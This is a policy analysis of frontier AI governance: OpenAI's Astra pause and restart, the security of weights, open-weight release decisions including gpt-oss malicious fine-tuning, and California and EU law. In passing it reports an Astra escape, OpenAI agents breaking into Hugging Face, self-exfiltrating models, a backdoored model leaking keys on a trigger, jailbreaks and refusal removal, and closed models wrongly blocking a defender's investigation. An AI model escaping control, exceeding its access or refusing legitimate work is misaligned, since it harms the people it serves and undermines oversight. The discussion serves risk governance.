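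When Astra approached the threshold, OpenAI tightened its security requirements, including the protection and encryption of the weights. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them and allowed the rest to continue. This is defensible if saying that one "cannot rule out" that the model is Critical is weaker than finding that it is. Under Anthropic's old rule, the same doubt would have been enough to treat the model as over the threshold.

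On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs remained paused. Monitoring alone added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

The conditions for restarting differed between individual jobs and the largest run. An individual job had to move to an environment with stronger isolation, where breaking into one part would not by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. It also needed monitoring, which for Astra covered all tool use. Engineers can test most of these conditions. OpenAI prioritised moving its safety research. Before restarting the largest run, OpenAI wanted smaller experiments to examine the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and gather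 more evidence that the model would act as intended. It didn't publish how much evidence would be enough, or who would decide.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. It declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began to release the model to selected customers. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. But OpenAI was writing the tougher requirements, moving its work to meet them and judging the results within the same few weeks. The escape that led to the 11-day halt in September showed that the new controls also had gaps.

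### When a rival releases first

While a company waits for better protection, a competitor may release a similar model without it. In that case, the clause on rivals from the Thursday launch example lets OpenAI lower its own requirements, provided that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. OpenAI must also share information to support the claim that its safeguards are more protective.

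The reasoning is easiest to accept for filters. If a rival has published the weights of a model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to answer the same questions. The published weights can't be withdrawn, so the risk added by answering may stay small permanently.

Relaxing the security of the weights is harder to accept than relaxing filters. If OpenAI's model is better than the rival's, a thief who takes it gains something that nobody could download before. And if the rival only offers hosted access with poor filters, it might repair them within a week, but a copy stolen from OpenAI in the meantime would remain in circulation. The framework sometimes uses "safeguards" to include security controls, so the clause may well allow OpenAI to relax security as well as filters. Limiting the clause to filters would be safer because OpenAI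 can strengthen them again later.

Because OpenAI must remain more protective, it cannot just copy the worst developer, but that developer still determines how far OpenAI's standards can fall. OpenAI also sets no deadline for restoring its old requirements if the other developer improves.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a looser version, under which Anthropic could consider lowering its safeguards if a rival was merely on track to pass a threshold soon without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious case to the US government for regulation, but it didn't promise to stay ahead of the rival. Version 3 makes comparisons with rivals a regular part of the policy, but requires Anthropic to publish what it knows about competitors' safeguards and how this affected its decision, and to get approval from the board and the Trust when the comparison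 plays a major part.

### Months of security work and a lead of seven weeks

Companies are tempted to use these clauses largely because good security takes a long time. RAND designed its SL3 controls to be introduced over six to 12 months. On the capability index compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation, a model has typically held the lead for roughly seven weeks. If a company began the security work only when its model was ready, the lead could change about four times before the work was finished if it took six months, or about seven times if it took a year.

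The comparison exaggerates how much waiting would set a company back, because the company can reuse this security for later models. It can also start early. If the work takes 12 months and the company begins nine months before the model is ready, the delay is three months, or nearly twice the typical lead. If it begins a year ahead, there is no delay. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

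The short lead also limits Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead. If it had a seven-week lead and needed six months to secure a highly capable model, the promise would lapse with more than four months of work remaining. Anthropic could choose to wait longer, and topping an index isn't the same as having a significant lead as Anthropic uses the term. But if leads are generally this short, the promise will seldom last long enough to complete a security project.

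### How firm should the condition be?

The best argument for discretion is that a careful company's pause may achieve little or even do harm. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. A fixed rule can also require the wrong controls. Anthropic found that listing specific controls for future models was too rigid, and attackers may change their methods faster than a board can amend a policy.

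This argument applies better to pauses in research than to the protection of weights. Losing a better model would do harm even if Anthropic's rival had poor security. A leading developer with weak security may lose its advances to the less careful groups it is worried about. A company that delays a model's release can also continue some research on it in a secured cluster, as OpenAI did with the Astra jobs that met its new requirements.

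A firm condition helps most when decision-makers are under pressure. Before a model exists, an executive can agree fairly easily that it should have strong protection. Once the model is ready and a competitor is about to launch, the same executive has many reasons to find the existing protection adequate. Anthropic's experience supports this, since the company says its old policy pushed it to develop better safeguards by requiring them for launch.

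But a firm condition offers little protection if the company can easily change it. In May 2025 Anthropic didn't need to waive its security standard, because it could amend the standard before applying it. A company could prevent this by delaying any amendment that weakens security for a fixed period, perhaps six months, so that the change would come too late for a model already close to release. An urgent exception would need the consent of directors or trustees with no financial stake in the launch, a published reason and an expiry date. Executives could still change the list of controls at any time if an independent assessor agreed that the new ones were at least as strong.

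## Who decides to publish weights, and who answers for them afterwards?

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over how people use the model, so it needs to decide on publication separately, even if it already sells access to the model. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Meta's 2025 framework gave the decision to a leadership team without listing its members. Responsibility after publication is less clear, because other people take over most of the safeguards and nobody has settled who is responsible when someone alters a model and does harm with it.

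### Why a hosted model needs a second decision

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned the accounts, reported them and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic could do this only because Claude runs on a system the company oversees.

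A developer can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The security firm Mindgard spent a week getting Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to abandon its restrictions. By Mindgard's account, the model then gave recipes for chemical weapons. Moonshot could train a more resistant version, but it can't make people replace the copies they have.

Safety tests of a hosted product are also weak evidence about the published model, because anyone with the weights can retrain them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI said it had offered its GPT-3 models through an interface instead of publishing them because it couldn't adjust access to a published model if harmful uses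 emerged. Its Preparedness Framework lists releasing an existing model's weights as a change that can require a new safety review.

That review may need a stricter threshold. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. Filters and account bans reduce some of the risk from a hosted model. With open weights, one skilled team can remove the safeguards and republish the result for people who could not have done it themselves. Reviewers therefore have to consider the most capable attacker, even if nearly everyone who downloads the model is harmless. Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models, so this advice comes partly from a company that would have to follow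 it.

### How OpenAI estimated the worst use of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute them. Training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Its weights take up about 65 gigabytes, and it runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

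OpenAI first confirmed that the ordinary version of the larger model did not reach the High threshold in any area its framework covers. It then tried to make the model as dangerous as it could by training the finished model further. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who did this work at OpenAI, call the process malicious fine-tuning and describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

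The team first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, until it refused almost none. This did not noticeably damage its other abilities. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material. It was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 exercises in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

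The table compares the altered model with human experts on OpenAI's four main biology tests.

| Test | Expert score | Result for the altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about making a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong individual; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
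| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below |

The altered model was good at answering questions but worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. Someone trying to make a pathogen would need both skills, so this weakness is reassuring, although a person with laboratory experience could make up for it.

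OpenAI also compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below High. Wallace and colleagues found that the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on practical know-how and lower on the other three tests. In the model card, however, o3 ranks first on practical know-how. The difference may be because the researchers tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the card covers the released one.

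Fine-tuning added little to the model's hacking ability. The fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level exercises and failed every unaided attempt at a complete attack on a simulated network. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries at each professional exercise to solve 75 per cent of them. That many attempts on a live system would probably alert its defenders, but an attacker searching publicly available code for flaws could fail as often as necessary without being noticed.

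These figures are estimates of the worst case, but a real attacker might do better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used limited training data and simple software tools. The downloaded file will also keep working, so attackers can keep trying for years with methods that nobody had in 2025.

OpenAI had earlier tried to limit the danger by filtering hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halving several sets of biology data. The halving had little visible effect, as gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without halving the data. Tse and colleagues are more hopeful about filtering and cite studies in which models that never learned hazardous material resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than models patched afterwards. Both findings may be right, because a model can still learn a fact from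 half as many documents.

### What the outside reviewers could change

The SAG reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, even after the fine-tuning. The model card doesn't name the person who then approved publication. Sam Altman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, appear in its alphabetical list of contributors, but so do many people who had no power to approve publication.

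OpenAI also asked METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine its method. These outside reviewers received an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI said it wanted a review of its methods because repeating the fine-tuning would have taken too many resources.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. Some of these changes strengthened the simulated attack, such as adding training on faulty laboratory procedures. OpenAI also created the test based on unpublished procedures, so a model couldn't have seen the answers online. It corrected an existing test that had overstated models' abilities, but rejected a proposal to drop that test from its thresholds, because no other test measured the same skill.

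METR (2025) explains that its review did not evaluate the merits of publishing the weights, and that it could recommend only steps OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR also wasn't asked about a better-funded party, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model for legitimate work and publishes the result. An attacker could then start from that version without paying for its training, and OpenAI's assumption about the attacker's budget would no longer hold.

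METR's main unresolved concern was what would count as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't disclose or explain them. The reviewers could therefore judge whether the tests were demanding enough, but couldn't know what result would have stopped the release. OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication, and asked METR to remove a reference to a confidential draft. METR reports that its conclusions did not change.

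### When rivals have already published something similar

OpenAI had a second reason to think the release was acceptable. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored close to gpt-oss, so publishing gpt-oss would give attackers little they couldn't download elsewhere.

That conclusion depended partly on timing. SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally stronger than DeepSeek's R1-0528, the best open-weight model available when it began its tests. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the review, and OpenAI found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss in its own comparison. Their release reduced the added risk of publishing within weeks, without making OpenAI's model any safer. The comparison was conservative in one respect, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model and the other models might also have scored higher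 with the same treatment.

But every developer can use this argument in turn. If five companies successively publish models that each score three points above the previous best, the best published score rises by 15 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. A company could do so by setting a capability level above which it won't publish a model, whatever its rivals have released. OpenAI's High threshold could serve that purpose if the company disclosed which scores count as High.

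### Meta's choices, from LLaMA to Muse

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its new language model, to researchers who applied for access. Within about two weeks someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network, where anyone could download them. RAND counted this leak as irreversible. Meta had decided to share the model only with people it approved, but in practice each person who received the weights could decide whether to publish them.

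Meta deliberately published its next model, Llama 2, in July 2023 and kept releasing open-weight models through Llama 4 in 2025. It relied on licences to rule out some uses. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Chinese users had adapted Meta's models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited. Meta could object but had no technical means of preventing such use.

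By the time Llama 4 came out, Meta had a published process for these decisions. Under its 2025 framework, Meta would not release a model it classed as high risk until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate, and a leadership team made the final decision. But Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced models without publishing an assessment against the framework, which didn't commit it to publish one. The leadership team may have examined the models carefully, but outsiders had no way to check.

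In 2026 Meta kept one new model, Muse Spark, closed and published the weights of another, Muse Glimmer. The company now seems to decide model by model. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has long argued publicly for open models, but that doesn't establish who approved either decision. Meta could at least publish the test results for both models, which would show roughly where it sets the threshold for publishing weights.

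### Evidence for each wider stage

A developer can widen access to a model in stages before publishing its weights. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the risk that people could use the model's abilities for harm. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened hosted access, and it published the weights last.

Tse and colleagues divide models into three zones. They recommend publication if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning (green), staged or restricted release if the risk is tolerable only with safeguards (yellow), and suspension if the model crosses a red line. They largely let the developer decide what evidence each step of a staged release requires. The table gives one possible set of requirements, using the kinds of tests that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

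| Stage | Evidence that would justify it | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers use the model on the developer's machines | Staff have tested a version without refusals and written down which results would stop the release | All further access |
| The public gets hosted access | Testers rarely get past the filters, and staff can detect misuse and ban accounts | Accounts, features or the whole service |
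| Approved organisations download the weights | The model stays below the danger threshold after malicious fine-tuning, and each recipient can protect the file | Very little if one recipient leaks it |
| Anyone can download the weights | The model stays below the threshold by a wide margin, outside reviewers have checked the method, and the total risk from published models is acceptable | Only the official download page |

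A good record in hosted use doesn't justify either kind of download. Six months without incidents would be evidence that the filters and monitoring work, but those safeguards don't come with the weights. The record would also reveal little about what someone could do by retraining the model. The developer therefore needs new tests, as well as more time, before moving from hosted access to downloads.

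The LLaMA leak is a good reason to be nearly as strict about approved downloads as about full publication. A developer might reasonably trust each of 200 laboratories and still expect one of them to leak the weights. If the developer would be alarmed to see the weights on a public site, it should let those laboratories use the model on its own machines instead of letting them download it.

Each stage also needs a result that would stop the process. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI published the GLM-5.3 weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. But a model can fail an evaluation that has been completed, and a company that has already announced a publication date will find it hard to let bad results stop the release. It would be better to announce the tests first and the date after the model has passed them.

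### Committees inside and outside the company

Tse and colleagues cite proposals for developers to set up open-source governance committees, assess security risks before release and prepare emergency plans. Such a committee could see confidential test results and act quickly. But if the chief executive appoints its members and can ignore their advice, it will have the same weakness as the SAG. The company should need the committee's consent to publish, and at least one member should have no stake in the company's success.

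The security owner should also take part in the decision to publish. Attackers may practise on a published model before attacking unpublished models that resemble it, and the security owner is most likely to think of this. Including the security owner would also prevent one team from spending millions of dollars protecting weights that another team is about to give away.

Toh and Jain would move much of the decision outside the company. In their September 2026 proposal, an independent body such as a national AI safety institute would certify each model for one of three tiers. Weak models meant for learning would have open weights. Models for research and business might have open or restricted weights, depending on how capable they are. The most capable models would not be publicly downloadable, and their users would need approval and leave a record.

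The body would score a model on its capability, autonomy, the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The worst score would determine the tier, so a moderately capable model that could act for long periods with authority over outside systems might be placed in the top tier. A model whose safeguards others could remove would get the narrowest access in its tier, or move up a tier until the developer had better evidence.

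This last rule would affect nearly every open-weight model. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods for making models forget hazardous knowledge. A small model that can't do serious harm doesn't need safeguards that survive such fine-tuning, so the body would have to apply the rule mainly to models near the frontier.

It is harder to settle who would enforce the tiers. An American institute can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model, and Americans could then download it. Toh and Jain suggest an international standards body, which would take years to set up and might have no power over a company that ignored it. Governments have recognised that restricting the publication of frontier weights is one of the strongest safeguards available, but Zhang notes that they have no clear procedure for deciding when to do it.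 For now the developer decides, and the improvement it could make soonest is to set up an internal committee with a real veto.

### Who is responsible after publication

The developer remains responsible for its decision to publish, the quality of the tests behind that decision, and the accuracy of the documents it released with the weights. If a new flaw is discovered, the developer can warn users and publish a corrected version. Tse and colleagues suggest that it watch for misuse indirectly, for instance by looking at altered versions on public sites and at abuse of similar hosted models.

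People who modify a model become responsible for what they change. If a company fine-tunes a model to give medical advice and weakens its refusals in the process, that company is in the best position to test for the problem. The weakening can be accidental, since even harmless training data can erode a model's safeguards. Under EU rules, a company that changes a model significantly enough can take on the provider's legal duties.

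Hosting sites decide which versions of a model to carry. Hugging Face, the largest of them, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a technique for removing refusals. Researchers may have good reasons to use such models, but a site whose own search finds them under that name can't easily claim not to know about them. Sites can remove a version or check the identity of people who download it. The limits a developer places on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads an altered copy.

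An organisation that runs an open-weight model itself has to supply the protection that a hosted service would have included. Joint guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia recommends input and output filters, access limits, and human oversight, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A hospital that saves money by running a free model may therefore need to spend some of the savings on security staff.

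After publication, the developer's security owner no longer has to keep the file secret, but does have to help people check that their copy is genuine. The usual method is for the developer to sign the file cryptographically with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that their copy is identical to the original. The security firm ProjectDiscovery demonstrated the risk of altered copies by using a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in an open-weight model from Alibaba. When the model saw a particular trigger, it handed over the passwords and keys of the project it was working on. Ordinary tests might never include that trigger. A signature check would reveal that the file had changed, though it can't establish that the original was safe.

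The security owner therefore has to protect the signing key and the company's account on the hosting site. A thief with both could publish a tampered model that looked official. The owner also has to guard unpublished files, including earlier checkpoints and any dangerous versions made for testing. OpenAI didn't release its maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss. If it kept them, a thief could avoid the effort and expense of doing that fine-tuning.

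Responsibility for harm done with a published model is the least settled issue, and Tse and colleagues treat it as an open question. Suppose a developer publishes a model, a hobbyist removes its refusals, a hosting site distributes the modified version, and a criminal uses it to attack a water company. The criminal is plainly to blame. The developer, the hobbyist and the site all made the attack easier, and each can blame the others.

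It would be unfair to hold a developer responsible for everything that strangers do with its model, but the developer should expect some of them to remove the safeguards. Mindgard's founder told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version without them. A reasonable standard would be whether the developer tested for the alterations it should have expected, and whether the results justified publication. A company that tested its model only with the safeguards in place has a poor defence by that standard, but OpenAI has a fairly good one for gpt-oss.

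### Should companies publish their most capable models?

Publishing weights has large benefits, some of which hosted access can't provide. Researchers can study a model's inner workings and check its developer's claims. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records elsewhere. People who speak languages that big companies neglect can adapt the model to those languages. Businesses don't have to depend on a few suppliers that could raise prices or withdraw the service.

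Open weights can also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked the work as if it were an attack, so Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote that month that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers, and urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic didn't sign, and days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

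The case against publication is strongest for the most capable models. Even the worst altered version of a weak model can't do much damage, so losing control of it matters little. As models improve, the possible damage grows, but the developer still has almost no control over published copies. Defenders get the same model as attackers, but they have to protect every weak point, while an attacker needs only one. Zhang cites early polling of experts that suggests attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term.

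Withholding a model's weights gives defenders valuable time, though supporters of openness can reply that it achieves little if a rival will soon publish something similar. Zhang cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. In that time, a software company with early hosted access to a powerful model can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equivalent. The company would lose this head start if a leading developer published its best model at once.

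The Hugging Face case is a problem for this argument because closed models failed a legitimate defender when it needed them. Developers could reduce the problem by approving hospitals, utilities and security teams for less restricted hosted access before an emergency. This wouldn't help organisations developers overlook or distrust, or those in countries they don't serve. Open-weight models somewhat below the frontier would still be useful to these organisations, and OpenAI's tests suggest that publishing such a model can be defensible.

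For the most capable models, it is better for now to start with hosted access, because a company can still publish the weights later but can't withdraw them once they are out. The company should review the decision on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months, and publish its reasons each time. Otherwise safety could become a permanent excuse for keeping a profitable model closed.

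## What must companies assign by law, and to whom?

California and the European Union both require developers of the most capable models to address the security of unreleased weights and the risks of releasing a model. Both place these duties on the company without requiring it to name one person responsible for the weights. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closest, because it asks a company to divide responsibility for severe risks among its directors, executives, operational teams and auditors.

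### California's duty to publish a framework and follow it

California enacted Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the text, defines these as companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Later fine-tuning counts towards the computing total.

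A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. It must also explain how the company reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, and which internal governance practices ensure that staff carry out these processes.

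The Act makes a developer describe its security practices and follow them, but doesn't set a level of security. A developer that doesn't do what it described breaks the law, which gives it a reason to be vague about who is in charge. If it publishes a rule that its CISO must approve every copy of the weights, one engineer who makes a copy without asking could put it in breach. Promising only "appropriate governance" carries much less risk. A developer can also change an inconvenient rule, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

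"Deploy" in the Act means making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, so it covers open-weight release as well as hosted access. Giving a model to an outside evaluator mainly for testing doesn't count as deployment. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it deploys a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

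The rules on reporting a theft are weak. Unauthorised access to the weights, or their theft, is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer then has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a foreign government stole a company's best model, the company might therefore have nothing to report under this provision until someone was killed or injured. By then, it could be very hard to trace the harm back to the theft.

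Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. A company would probably worry more about being sued by the attorney general, whose office sued OpenAI in November 2026, than about the fine.

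### Staff who report a problem

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger or a breach of the Act to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or a colleague authorized to investigate. The company can't forbid this by contract or punish them for it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

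A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

This is the only part of the Act that gives directors a role of their own. It would have helped the OpenAI employees who spent years raising security concerns with their superiors, because the directors would have received such warnings on a schedule. The Act doesn't require directors to respond to what they read, but they would find it hard to claim later that they didn't know.

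SB 53's whistleblower protection depends on a person's job. Someone who monitors the weights for theft is probably covered, but a researcher who happens to notice an unencrypted copy may not be. Without that coverage, the researcher would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the same class of models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026. Illinois SB 315 requires audits. California's lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 from their bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which left fewer companies with the heavier duties. How much an auditor can learn about who is really in charge depends on what the auditor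 is allowed to see.

### The EU's duty to secure the weights

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Their providers must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, and keep an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Providers have had to comply for new models since 2 August 2025 and have until 2 August 2027 for older ones, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

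"Adequate" is a vague standard, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) fills in the detail for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but only formal European standards create a legal presumption of it. The EU has since removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid.

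A company that signs the Code agrees to protect its models against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. It must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders. The Code counts senior managers, researchers, spies who get hired, accidental leaks, and AI models that copy themselves out of the company's systems as insider threats. An exclusion like Anthropic's for employees who can request access to the weights would be hard to reconcile with this definition. The company still decides how much protection against insiders is enough.

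The Code also lists specific measures for unreleased weights:

- The company keeps a secure register of every device and location that stores them.
- It encrypts them in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only for legitimate use, in memory that doesn't retain them.
- It authorises each person and program with access through an interface, and checks the list at least every six months.
- It runs background checks on employees and contractors who have access to the weights or might reasonably get it.

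A signatory may replace any of these with something that achieves the same aim. The register resembles an ISO 27001 asset inventory, except that the Code doesn't require an owner for each entry.

The security duty ends when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It also doesn't apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can already download. This exemption is reasonable for a single old model, since a thief would gain little. But each new open-weight release can free other companies from the duty to protect some of their closed models.

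A signatory may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Withdrawing or recalling a model does little once its weights are public.

The Code is stricter than California law about reporting thefts. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including the removal of weights, within five days of becoming aware of the model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report, even if nobody was hurt. If a company found on 1 March that someone had copied its weights, it would have to send a first report to the EU's AI Office by 6 March, but it might never have to report the theft to California.

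### Which levels of the company must have duties

The Code asks signatories to define responsibilities for severe risks at up to five levels: the directors who supervise the company (or another suitable independent body), the executives who run it, the operational teams, any internal auditors and any external auditors. A company can presume that it has met this part of the Code if it allocates the Code's four responsibilities as follows, to a degree that suits the risks of its models.

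| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A specific committee of the supervising directors, or an independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research or product, and managers under them |
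| Support and monitoring | Helping with that work and checking it, including by assessing risks | An executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the supervising directors whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, such as giving oversight to one director.

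The division between ownership and monitoring is the most useful part. It lets a product executive such as OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux take charge of a risk, but requires a colleague who isn't responsible for releasing products to check his work. Dane Stuckey, the company's CISO, might be that colleague, though OpenAI hasn't said so.

Under the Code, the company's management must also make sure that the people with these responsibilities have suitable resources, including staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. For example, a monitoring executive who can't see the list of people with access to the weights lacks one of these resources.

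The Code is weaker on authority. It doesn't give the monitoring executive the power to stop a release or refuse a copy of the weights. It lists independence, freedom to challenge decisions, anonymous staff surveys and a ban on retaliation as indicators of a healthy risk culture, but doesn't require them. A company could therefore fill all four roles correctly and still let its chief executive overrule the people in them.

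The roles also cover severe risks as a whole, and the Code does not require any of the four people to be responsible for the weights in particular. A company could therefore have one risk owner for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons, each assuming that someone else was protecting the weights from theft.

Companies apparently needed help interpreting these commitments. More than 15 months after the Code appeared, the European Commission published a report on how to interpret them, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The report concentrates on the four responsibilities because they most needed clarification, and it includes a detailed checklist. It also draws on practice in other safety-critical industries.

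Signatories must describe how they allocate responsibility in a framework they give to the AI Office. For each model, they must also report how they made the decision to proceed and whether outsiders influenced it. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may therefore know much more than anyone else outside the company about who approved a release.

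### What the Commission has been able to do since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that it can now demand documents from a provider and test the model if these aren't enough. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The German trade site etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to depend on what companies tell it.

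A company with inadequate safeguards faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than California's $1 million.

The Commission used these powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. In one set, the Commission asked about outside evaluations and about safety and security, including how companies guard their models against physical, human and AI-related risks. It sent the other set, on copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, says the developers of the most capable models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

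Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed the requests to Euractiv but wouldn't name the recipients (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, "The EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices"). In October she said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) ("AI attacks"). She also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market.

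A request for information is an early step and doesn't imply that a company has broken the law. But in practice someone needs to be in charge, because the company has to answer by a deadline and risks a fine if the answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. Whoever drafts the reply has to find out who controls the weights, which nobody may have asked before.

### The White House accord

The US federal government has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord.

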